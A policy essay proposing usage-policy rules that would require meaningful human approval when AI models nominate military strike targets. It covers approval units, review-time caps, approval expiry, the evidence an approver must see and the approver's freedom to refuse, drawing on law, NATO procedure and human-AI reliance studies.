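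The words would still lose some of their force outside the law. "Meaningful" is as vague in the British act as in the Geneva talks, but the ICO can publish examples such as the red applicants, and judges can settle disputes in public. Under a private contract, the customer may insist on its own reading for years without a ruling. The laboratory also can't demand records or impose fines as a regulator can, unless the contract grants it similar powers.

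The person who complains is even harder to replace. The woman in the SCHUFA case knew that a lender had turned her down, and Uber's drivers knew that they could no longer log in. They had a right to ask why, and by using it they brought the scoring and the reviews before a court. Someone who survives a mistaken air strike usually cannot find out whether software proposed it or how long an officer looked at the file. Under a military contract, the customer's own staff may be the only people who know that an approval was token.

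## What should count as one decision that needs its own approval?

Each job applicant receives one decision, so the ICO can ask employers to review every decision. Attacks are harder to divide into single decisions. A general who approves a bombing campaign makes one decision, and so does an officer who approves one missile. If a usage policy requires "human approval" without specifying what each approval may cover, one signature at the start of a war could cover every strike in it.

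The number of approvals needed depends on what counts as one decision, as an invented example shows. One officer works a 12-hour shift as the only approver in a targeting cell. During the shift, a model sends her 240 nominations, each for a different target, an average of one every three minutes. The army is running four missions, each in its own valley. The targets belong to six classes: rocket launchers, artillery, air-defence radars, supply trucks, command posts and weapons stores. Of the 240 targets, 150 are vehicles in 30 convoys of five, and the other 90 stand alone. If she approves everything, 60 targets will need a second strike.

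| What one approval covers | What it leaves to the software | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign: every attack in the war | Where to attack, what kinds of target, which objects and when | 1, perhaps weeks before the shift |
| A mission: every attack in one valley for a stated purpose | What kinds of target, which objects and when | 4 |
| A class: for example, all rocket launchers | Which objects are rocket launchers, which ones to attack and when | 6 |
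| A defined group: one particular convoy | The order and timing of attacks on its vehicles | 120 (30 convoys and 90 lone targets) |
| A single target: one truck | When to attack it and whether to attack again | 240 |
| A single engagement: one strike on one truck | How to guide the weapon | Up to 300 |

The number of approvals jumps from 6 to 120 once a person has to look at actual objects. Even if the broad units were combined, so that each approval covered one class in one valley, the officer would give at most 24 approvals and the model would still pick all 240 targets.

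### Choosing a category and choosing an object

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a University of Exeter working paper, Sari (2026) uses NATO's targeting procedure to explain what "selecting" a target involves. NATO's governing council first approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts find particular objects, compile a file on each and check how reliable the intelligence is. Reviewers then decide whether each object is a lawful target, and a commander approves a ranked list. Finally, the crew carrying out the attack confirms that it has found the right object. On this account, selection gradually narrows many candidates to a few. Software could in principle take over any of the steps, so an officer may truthfully claim to have "selected" targets when she chose only the category.

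Approving a category of targets does not satisfy the law. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the other checks. An officer who approves a category has dealt only with legal status, and only in general terms. Even if every rocket launcher is a lawful target, someone or something still has to confirm that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher and not a lorry. The officer also can't weigh the expected harm to civilians without knowing where the launcher is parked.

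How much a class approval leaves undecided depends on the class. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting drone, which detects the same signal that puts a target in the approved class. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts its attack. Sari compares this with an imagined weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition. This weapon would search an area for artillery and mobile air defences, compare its camera images with features it had learned, rank the objects that match and divide its attack among them. Those features are only proxies for the facts that make an object a lawful target, so the approval is no more reliable than the match between the features and those facts.

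An approval that covers "hostile radars" leaves less to the machine than one that covers "artillery", and much less than one that covers "supply trucks", which look like other trucks. Even when the machine correctly identifies a radar, the match doesn't show who lives nearby.

The Geneva report makes the same distinction, between a class of targets and a specific group that people have determined themselves. In the example, a convoy that the officer has identified on one road is a specific group, while "all supply trucks on the northern road today" is a class, even if only one convoy turns up.

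In a United Nations transcript from 31 August 2026, Bangladesh's delegate objected to the word order in "specific group of targets", saying it could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. He preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean that a person had determined each member. Panama and Colombia also wanted this wording and attributed the suggestion to the ICRC, but the chair kept the original order. Norway read the phrase more loosely. In the next day's transcript, its delegate gave a vehicle with a known licence plate as an example of a single target, and accepted that people need not have singled out each tank in a convoy.

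Norway's reading suits an armoured column in open desert, where nobody expects a civilian vehicle. It is riskier for supply trucks, since a family car or an ambulance may have joined the convoy for safety. Bangladesh's version would work better in a usage policy. The officer could then approve a convoy with one click, but only after someone had looked at all five vehicles. She would give 120 approvals on her shift instead of 240, though somebody would still have to check 240 objects.

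A sensible default is therefore one approval for each target, or for each group in one place whose members a person has identified individually. The approval should cover one attack. A second missile fired moments after the first one missed needs no new approval, but a second strike ordered after a damage report does, because neighbours and ambulance crews may have reached the building by then. Counting such strikes separately could require as many as 60 more approvals in the example.

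### Lists and advance orders

Suppose the officer in the example receives all 240 nominations as a list with an "approve all" button. One click should not count as 240 separate approvals, though a customer could argue that it does because the log will contain 240 entries. The targets are spread over four valleys and six classes, so they are not a group in any useful sense, and software chose all of them.

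A ban on approving any list of targets would rule out ordinary military practice. NATO's commander signs a target list only after analysts and reviewers have examined each entry, and the crew must still identify the target before attacking. The signature is one of several human checks, whereas a click on "approve all" may be the only one.

According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian military manuals state explicitly that putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete the duty to verify it. Forces must keep reassessing the target until they attack. A policy could accept a signed list if a named person has examined each entry and somebody identifies each target again before the strike. If software examined the entries, each of the 240 should count as a nomination that still needs its own decision. The simplest safeguard is to leave the "approve all" button out of the product.

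An order given days in advance is harder to judge, because the commander may have thought about it carefully. Suppose she authorises attacks on Monday against "rocket launchers in this valley until Friday", and a drone finds one on Thursday. Under the Geneva text the drone is autonomous, because she specified only a class of target. Ireland's delegate warned in the United Nations debate that an operator's assessment degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. He was speaking about targets that people had already determined, and the problem is worse when they have determined only a category.

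Lawyers disagree about what Monday's order can achieve. The ICRC wants the commander to assess every possible strike before she activates the weapon. Sari replies that the commander can't verify a launcher that nobody has found yet, so part of the duty can't be fulfilled until Thursday. He also rejects the ICRC's view that only people may make legal assessments. That view, he argues, would make every weapon that chooses its own targets unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most governments believe. In his view, a sufficiently capable machine may complete the verification.

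His argument only partly supports a rule of one approval per target. He accepts that, other things being equal, people must take part where this is feasible and they would verify the target more reliably than the machine. This obligation probably covers a strike on a weapons store that will still be there in an hour, but it may not cover a strike on a launcher that will drive away within two minutes, because it weakens when human involvement would destroy the military advantage.

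A laboratory that doubts its models' reliability may ask for more than the law does, because an order given on Monday doesn't correct a model that mistakes a lorry for a launcher on Thursday. Under a per-target rule, Monday's order limits the search, and a person must still approve each target the model identifies. An army will lose some targets under this rule, and a laboratory should admit that when proposing it.

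### Swarms and broken links

The same rule can cover weapons that are reassigned in flight. Suppose twelve drones set off to attack twelve trucks that the officer has approved one by one. The enemy shoots down one drone, and another takes over its target. Her approval still covers the attack because the truck is the same, unless the replacement carries a larger warhead whose blast would reach nearby houses. But if the swarm detects a thirteenth truck and sends a spare drone after it, nobody has approved that target. A policy can therefore let the swarm reassign weapons among approved targets but forbid it from adding new ones.

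A usage policy would need to expressly forbid a weapon from switching to another target without new approval, because whether it can do so may depend only on a setting. Sari reports that, according to the manufacturer of the SPICE-250 bomb, the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it can't find its assigned target. The manufacturer has also described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. If a laboratory approved the bomb's software based on how one customer used it, the next customer might use it quite differently.

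A similar question arises if jamming cuts a drone's link twenty seconds before impact. If the drone's camera has followed the approved truck throughout, the officer's approval still identifies the object the drone will hit. But if the truck drives under a bridge and the drone locks on to another truck like it coming out the other side, the software has made a new selection, because she approved only the first truck.

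Sari notes that Norway's manual requires forces that lose sight of a person to identify that person again. A usage policy could extend this rule to vehicles. Approval would end when the drone lost track of its target, and a drone that couldn't contact a person for new approval would have to abandon the attack. An enemy could save some trucks by driving them under bridges to break tracking and jamming the drone's communications. But the alternative is to let the drone search for a replacement target, which the approval was supposed to prevent.

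### When one model approves another's proposals

A customer might connect a second model that checks the first one's nominations and approves those that look sound. The legal text doesn't clearly rule this out. Sari points out that the French version of Additional Protocol I refers to "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", which isn't limited to human beings. A policy intended to require human approval therefore has to specify that the approver must be human.

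Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, which is a serious argument for the second model. But the two models in a targeting cell may have been trained on similar data and will often analyze the same images, so they could both mistake a school for a barracks.

A laboratory can keep most of the benefit by letting the second model reject nominations but not approve them. If the second model rejects 180 of the 240 and the officer decides on the other 60, a person has still approved every strike. If it approves 180 itself and sends her only the 60 doubtful ones, 180 strikes go ahead without human approval. She handles 60 cases in both arrangements, and a customer could describe either as "AI-assisted human review".

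### When the model chooses what the approver sees

The largest gap in the existing definitions is decision support, which the Geneva description of autonomous weapons leaves out. Sari defines decision support partly by the human layer between a system's output and an attack, but also observes that some systems may reduce the operator's role to confirmation. SIPRI notes that some participants argue the Geneva group could cover decision support because its mandate extends to "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons, though the group's text still does not cover it.

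Sari proposes defining autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets, with "select" covering everything from finding an object to approving the attack. This is partly to prevent token human approval from taking a weapon out of the class, since a person who only clicks at the end has done only a small part of the selecting. The definition helps, but Sari would also keep the exclusion for weapons whose specific targets people have determined, and a customer could still claim that the person who clicked determined the target.

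A second difficulty remains even if the officer considers each nomination conscientiously. Suppose the model examined 6,000 vehicles and buildings to produce her 240 nominations. She can refuse any of the 240, but she knows nothing about the other 5,760. When an attacker can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage, Additional Protocol I requires choosing the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the model proposes a weapons store beside a clinic and leaves out an equally useful one in a forest, she may approve the strike beside the clinic because she doesn't know there is an alternative.

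Nobody can review 6,000 objects in a shift, and customers buy the software to reduce that number. But a person can approve the criteria the model uses to rank and discard targets, and approve them again whenever someone changes them. Approving the criteria and approving a strike are separate decisions, and neither should substitute for the other. A policy should also require approval for every target that a model proposes, ranks or filters, whether or not the product counts as a weapon. Otherwise a customer could avoid the rule by calling its product "decision support".

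### Missiles that arrive in seconds

The best argument against per-target approval comes from missile defence. If thirty missiles approach a ship within one minute, an officer who must approve each interception has two seconds per missile. She will either approve interceptions without looking or let some missiles through. Per-target approval is a bad rule here because it produces token approvals when the crew's lives depend on speed, and no navy would accept it.

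Automatic guns are also among the easier autonomous weapons to justify. Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and Sari notes that forces have used systems like it mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A missile flying at a ship is a military objective whoever fired it, and it will remain one for the next ten seconds.

A usage policy can make an exception for such cases without giving up the general rule. The Geneva group's 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), called on states to limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations. Those headings provide most of what the exception needs. For instance, it could let a ship's crew switch on automatic fire:

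- against missiles, rockets, shells and explosive drones that are heading for the ship;
- within five kilometres of it;
- for up to four hours, after which somebody has to decide again.

The figures are illustrative, and a base defending a town would need different ones. Under this exception, each period of automatic fire counts as one decision, so one approval covers every interception within it. The exception would not cover crewed aircraft, boats or people.

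The wording should avoid broad terms such as "self-protection". Türkiye used that term in a United Nations transcript for one of the functions it thinks a weapon may perform autonomously within parameters authorised beforehand. A customer could stretch it to cover an attack on the launcher that fired the missiles. That attack needs its own approval because the launcher may be parked beside houses and the officer usually has more than two seconds to look.

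Limiting the exception to incoming munitions doesn't protect an aircraft that the software mistakes for one, as the Patriot did with the British Tornado in 2003. The limits on place and duration reduce that danger, because a crew can keep automatic fire off when friendly jets or airliners are due to pass. A navy that uses the exception still accepts some risk to aircraft in return for protecting the ship. None of the 240 nominations in the example would qualify, since they are all for vehicles and installations on the ground.

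## How much time must the approver have, and when should an approval expire?

An officer studies a nomination for 15 minutes and approves a strike on a house. If the strike follows six hours later, a family may have moved back in, and her careful review won't protect them. It won't protect the neighbours either if the drone may keep searching the district for three days. A usage policy therefore needs separate limits on:

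- review time: how long the approver has before she must decide;
- the age of an approval: how much time passes between her decision and the strike;
- the reach of an approval: how long, and over what area, a system may act on it.

An approval must meet both the minimum review time and the expiry limit. If an approver clicks four seconds after the nomination appears, just before impact, the approval has not expired, but it is still a token approval because four seconds is too short for a real review.

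### How many decisions fit into a shift

The officer who receives 240 nominations in a 12-hour shift has 720 minutes, so she can give each one three minutes at most, and only if she never takes a break. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, she can decide 48 of them, and the army needs five approvers for all 240. The general cap is:

decisions per shift ≤ (approvers × working minutes per approver) ÷ minutes per review

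*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same constraint to patent offices, courts and academic journals. If reviewing every item properly would take more time than is available, either some items get no review or all of them get a worse one. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

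Only time spent on reviews should count as working minutes. If meals, briefings and handovers take two hours of the shift, the officer can decide 40 nominations and the army needs six approvers. Refusals should count towards the cap too. Otherwise a customer could send her all 240, have her reject 192 at a glance, and report only 48 approvals.

Setting the same review time for every target is crude, because a radar on a bare hilltop needs less checking than a weapons store beside a clinic. A policy could allow four minutes for each radar like this and 30 for each such store, then add up the minutes. The officer could then decide on 60 radars and 16 stores in her 720 minutes.

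### Why a cap works better than a minimum number of seconds

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and each strike. Its main evidence comes from studies of drivers who take back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Commanders could require more than five seconds, or waive the minimum when operations demanded it.

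The officer can't find out who lives in a building in five seconds, though that may be enough time for a driver to notice that the car ahead is braking. At five seconds each, the officer could clear all 240 nominations in 20 minutes. According to the article, the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. If the crew didn't question the machine's classification in a minute, they would hardly have done so in five seconds.

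A longer minimum review time would be better, but an approver can meet any minimum without reviewing anything. She can open a nomination, answer her email until the timer runs out, and then approve it. She can also open ten nominations at once so that their timers run together.

A cap on the number of reviews removes most of the reason to rush them, especially if the cap is hourly. At 15 minutes per review, the officer may decide four nominations an hour. If she clicks through all four in the first minute, the software shows her no more until the next hour, so rushing gains her commander very little. She may still waste the other 59 minutes, because the cap can't make her pay attention.

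Customers could also cheat by misreporting the numbers in the formula. They might list clerks as approvers, count one officer's full shift in two targeting cells, or describe forty scattered buildings as a single group. The limit therefore has to apply to named, qualified people across all their work, and to decisions as the policy defines them.

The policy must also cover what happens when nominations exceed the cap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government on AI agents in organisations, recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, above which the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. In a targeting cell, a nomination that nobody has answered should lapse. If the software treated a missing answer as approval, every strike above the cap would go ahead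 without review.

### Finding the right number of minutes

There seems to be no agreed figure for how long a person needs to review a strike. The Pentagon's directive gives no figure, and the ICRC asks for a careful assessment based on current information without saying how long it should take.

Regulators cap similar work in medical laboratories, where screeners examine slides of cell samples for cancer and a patient can die if they miss an abnormal one. Under US rules quoted by Roberson (2012), one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat that maximum as a target. Laboratories must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. A screener who examines 100 slides in eight hours has 4.8 minutes for each. In proposed revisions, New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) bases its calculations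 on 80 slides per eight hours, or six minutes each, not counting breaks and other duties.

Automation raised the limit: CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that in 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a machine that helps people screen slides and set the maximum at 200 slides a day when using it. Under later counting rules, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine picked out. The American Society of Cytopathology recommends an average of no more than 70 slides a day. The society warns, CAP Today reports, that the permitted rates are "extremely high" and may cause screeners to miss more disease. A military customer could likewise argue that a nomination should count as half because the model has already highlighted the important part of the image. The laboratory should agree only if a test shows that officers catch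 as many errors this way.

The figures for slides don't apply to strikes, because a screener has the whole sample under the microscope, while an officer may have to ask for a newer picture and wait for it. A customer can work out its own figure using a method Reid and colleagues describe. Experienced reviewers first study past nominations, with as much time as they need, to establish which ones were wrong. Officers then review the same cases, along with planted errors, at their normal workload, and the customer compares the results.

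Repeating the exercise at several workloads would show where extra time stops helping. Suppose officers catch 50% of the errors at three minutes per review, 80% at eight, 93% at 15 and 94% at 30. Fifteen minutes would then be a defensible figure, because doubling it adds only one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and real results might level off much earlier or later.

The exercise should last a whole shift, because an officer's results on her first ten nominations may be misleading. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after fifty requests. The exercise also can't reveal errors that even an unhurried reviewer would miss, such as a school that every available file lists as a barracks.

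### When should an approval expire?

The ICRC argues that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, while it is under way. It considers instructions issued in advance insufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after someone approves it.

A time limit is the simplest expiry rule, but the clock should start when a sensor collects the information, not when an officer approves the strike. If she approves it at noon using a picture taken at eight, the information is four hours old. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made combat identification significantly less effective. The group treats this as a reason not to make operators wait too long, but the finding concerns old data, so it is better evidence for short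 expiry times on moving targets.

The right limit depends on how quickly the facts can change. Approval to attack a radar on an uninhabited hill might reasonably last several hours. Approval to attack an occupied building might last only a few minutes unless somebody keeps watching it. Some changes should end or suspend an approval before its time runs out:

| Change after approval | Who or what could notice it | What should happen |
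|---|---|---|
| Civilians arrive near the target | A person watching live video | The strike stops until the approver has reassessed the likely harm |
| The target moves next to houses | Tracking software or a person | The approval ends |
| Soldiers leave a house they were using | An observer or new intelligence; a camera may miss it | The approval ends, because the house may be civilian again |
| The drone loses sight of the target | The drone's own software | The approval ends |
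| The army switches to a larger warhead or a new version of the model | The system's log | The approver decides again |

An approval need not expire every time the target moves. If a truck continues along an empty road, the approval to attack it can remain valid, since neither the target nor the danger to civilians has changed. A broken radio link is a harder case because nobody can then call off the attack, even if the drone still has the approved truck in view. The approval could remain valid if the link breaks in the last few seconds of an attack, but it should expire if the drone still has several minutes to fly.

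Someone has to look for these changes, or the army won't know to cancel the strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) concludes that autonomous weapons seem to need human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. A strike that a person approved an hour ago raises a similar problem, because the approval also rests on assumptions that may no longer be true.

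The approver can't keep watch over an approved strike if she has moved on to the next nomination. If each of her 48 approved strikes takes 20 minutes to carry out, watching them one at a time takes 960 minutes, more than another person's entire shift. The army has to include this work when it calculates how many people it needs. Software can help by suspending strikes when it detects a change, but only a person should be able to reinstate an approval.

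A delay also requires a new check, even if nobody has noticed a change. Reid and colleagues recommend that AI agents reconfirm their authority at the moment of action, especially after a handover, a delay, a failed attempt or a change of context. An air force that postpones a strike because of bad weather should likewise reconfirm its authority before striking.

### How long and how far may a weapon act on one approval?

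Limits on duration and area matter most when a weapon searches for its own targets, as in the exception for missile defence. A policy should set both, because a drone's reach grows quickly with time. In six minutes, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. In 30 minutes it can reach about 7,850 square kilometres, which is 25 times the area in five times the duration. The policy should also limit the number of strikes, because a drone with ten missiles can do a lot of damage in a small area.

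Boulanin and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether better technology could one day replace human judgement in an attack. But both camps accepted, at a minimum, limits on how a weapon operates, control over its environment, and some human interaction with it. They didn't set a number of hours or kilometres, because the acceptable duration and area depend on the weapon and the location. A weapon that attacks only warships might search an empty stretch of sea for hours. In a town, even a short search requires live supervision, because civilians may arrive within minutes.

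Lawyers also disagree about when an autonomous attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when someone activates the weapon, while others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. On the second view, a drone could circle for a day before any attack began. A contract can avoid the dispute by measuring time from activation.

States have required weapons to have a built-in expiry before. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention that required naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them, within one hour at most for unanchored mines. The ICRC similarly wants autonomous weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if nobody can supervise them and switch them off in time.

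### Can an army afford to wait?

Armed forces want to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that in 2000 the head of the US Air Combat Command wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes". A more recent goal is 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If each were a strike that needed a 15-minute review, the army would need 250 approvers working at once. Many tactical decisions are presumably less serious than a strike, though.

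Militaries have good reasons to want fast approvals. A rocket launcher may fire at a town, drive off within two minutes and fire again from somewhere else. A 15-minute review would let it escape, and its next salvo could kill people. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that even its five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that operate at machine speed.

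Review delays a strike only when the strike would otherwise be ready to go. Officers may know about a bridge, a depot or a headquarters for weeks before they attack it, and they can review the target while analysts collect pictures and crews prepare, even if the enemy has faster software.

The war against Iran gives a sense of how many approvers would be needed. US forces reportedly struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. Eight approvers a day on 12-hour shifts could have handled that average at 15 minutes per review, and 29 could have handled it at an hour per review. These figures leave out breaks, the people who watch targets, and the analysts who obtain new pictures. Even several times as many people would be a small addition to a campaign of that size.

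The rocket launcher is different because review time can decide whether it escapes. The army can shorten the wait by keeping an approver free for urgent cases. If five approvers are busy with 15-minute reviews at staggered times, one becomes available only every three minutes, which may be too late. Officers can also map the houses in a valley in the morning, so that the approver only has to check that the vehicle is a launcher and that no civilians have come near. If tests showed that she could do this reliably in one minute, the policy could allow a one-minute review for that kind of target. Some launchers would still get away and harm people the next time they fired.

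A customer may also say that its weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, but the ICRC rejects this as an excuse for omitting a precaution. If the attacker could feasibly have used a slower weapon that gave someone time to prevent civilian harm, the law may require the slower weapon.

Hiring more approvers won't be enough if the number of nominations keeps growing. Naito calculates that if reviewers' workload grows by 30% a year, doubling their capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito is writing about institutions that outsiders can flood with submissions. An army has more control over its workload, because it can set its own software to propose fewer targets.

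## What must the approver know and be free to do?

An officer who has 15 minutes to review each proposed target can spend all of that time reading the model's own summary. If the summary mislabels a school as a barracks, she will still approve a strike on a school. A usage policy must therefore specify what she must be able to see and ensure that she can refuse.

For the proposed strike on the militia commander's house, the table lists what the approver needs and what a customer could supply instead under a loosely worded policy.

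| What she needs | For the strike on the house | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying evidence | The drone video and intercepted calls, with the time of each | A paragraph summarising them |
| The model's uncertainty and known failures | The error rate of past nominations with the same score, and a warning that the model confuses relatives who share a phone | "Confidence: high" |
| Evidence against the proposal | Two calls that place the commander in another town | An empty box |
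| Expected civilian harm | How many people are likely to be there and next door at the planned hour, and what the planned warhead would do | "Low" |
| A source the model did not produce | A report from someone watching the house | A second summary by the same model |

If the box for evidence against the strike is empty, the approver cannot tell whether nobody found any or nobody looked. "No civilians observed" is also unclear if the drone watched the house for only two minutes. The file should therefore record who looked, when and for how long.

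Approvers have to learn about a system's known failures from testing, since the explanation of a single nomination may not reveal them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that explanations tend to clarify a system's routine decisions and may not expose its limits in unusual cases. Approvers are most useful in those cases.

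### Why the model's own explanation is not a check

A language model can clearly and plausibly explain why it proposed the house, but the explanation draws on the same data as the proposal. If the model has mistaken one brother for another, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake and make it more convincing.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether explanations from a large language model improve people's decisions. The 320 participants read short profiles and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

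The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the model more often than people who saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement with explained predictions was on cases the model got wrong. The participants were not experts and the model is old, though the researchers compared its explanations with those of newer models and didn't expect very different results.

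Expertise doesn't necessarily protect approvers from being misled by a wrong recommendation. The EDPS report describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They began by having 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. Participants got 37% right on their own, about 50% after seeing the AI's answer, and about 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

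The results were quite different for logic questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw the AI's answer with its written explanation got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for people who saw the answer alone. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5%, but that still left more than half uncorrected. One likely reason the explanations helped is that a logic question contains all the evidence needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. An explanation could similarly help an officer if it points to a particular video frame that she can open.

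People don't always use the evidence they are given. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations and links to sources reduced overreliance on AI, although few participants inspected the sources. A targeting screen could show the officer the pictures and prompt her to describe what she sees before it reveals the model's label, so that she has her own judgement to compare with the model's.

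Showing the model's uncertainty may help too, but the evidence is mixed. In a larger study with the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its errors, while people who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2%. However, the differences between the types of support weren't statistically significant, and probabilities didn't improve accuracy on the logic questions. A score is useful only if someone has checked it against real outcomes. For example, about a hundred of every thousand nominations that the model scores at 90% should turn out to be wrong.

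### What counts as an independent source

A second model can supply the independent check only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two models each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 10% still get through.

Real models seem to lie somewhere in between. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Neither paper tested models on drone pictures, but both give a reason not to count a second model as an independent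 check.

The first model's prose may also sway a second model. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. When the judges read a well-written explanation of the forecast, they became more confident but no more accurate, and seemed to get worse at noticing forecasts based on abnormal data. A customer who wants a second model to review nominations should at least withhold the first model's explanation from it.

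Better independent sources include a person watching the house, a new picture the approver requests herself, and a list of schools and hospitals kept by an aid organisation. A real photograph is weaker evidence if the model chose it from fifty, so the approver must be able to search the other forty-nine.

Two sources can also share an origin. If an analyst and a model had both relied on the outdated data behind the strike on the school in Minab, they would have given the same wrong answer. A policy should therefore require checking where each source got its information and when.

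### Freedom to refuse

An approver who spots a mistake may still approve a strike if refusing is difficult or risky. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight works only if the overseer can affect the outcome, has the relevant information, has self-control and intends to do the job properly. An employer can undermine all four conditions without changing the approval screen.

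The EDPS report gives examples from welfare offices. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume. The report adds that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

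A usage policy could respond with four requirements:

- **Competence.** The approver has trained on this kind of target and this version of the model, including its known failures.
- **Authority.** Her refusal stops the strike. The customer may not send the same nomination to other officers until one accepts it.
- **No quota or penalty.** Nobody sets her a target for approvals or ranks her by speed, and refusing takes no more paperwork than approving.
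- **Inaction counts as refusal.** If she is unsure, she can let a nomination lapse without having to prove that it is wrong.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds a "stop-the-line" power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. This would help an officer who finds three bad nominations in an hour and suspects a general fault in the model, since refusing them one by one wouldn't protect her colleagues from it. The checklist also suggests measuring how often people override the system. This rate is useful to know, but making it a target would encourage officers to reject sound nominations.

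An army can fairly object that refusals have downsides and that it can't give every junior officer a veto. A superior could be allowed to overrule a refusal, provided he examines the evidence and records the approval as his own. The army can also retrain an officer who keeps rejecting sound nominations, as long as it treats careless approvals at least as seriously.

Powerlessness may affect how responsible people feel as well as what they do. In a drone-oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash than participants with one.

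### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the most developed philosophical account of human control, which connects information with responsibility. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and apply them to the whole decision-making system, including the people and procedures as well as the machine.

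The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts behind those reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that knowledge has to vary with the facts. Someone who knows that it is raining wouldn't believe it if the sky were clear. If there are children in a house under attack, the system must detect them and the attack must stop. The system must also detect when the children leave.

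A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting model might likewise recognise barracks by their perimeter walls, which could work in most cases but lead it to classify a walled school as a barracks.

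An officer who approves whatever appears on her screen fails the same test. Even if every strike she approved today was lawful, she would also have approved them if there had been children in the houses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue for this reason that a person's mere presence in the loop is not enough, and give the example of someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on.

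However, they don't require a human decision just before each attack. The relevant reasons may be those of designers, commanders or lawmakers, and limiting where a machine operates can make tracking easier. A ship's missile-defence gun could therefore pass if its crew chooses carefully when to switch it on.

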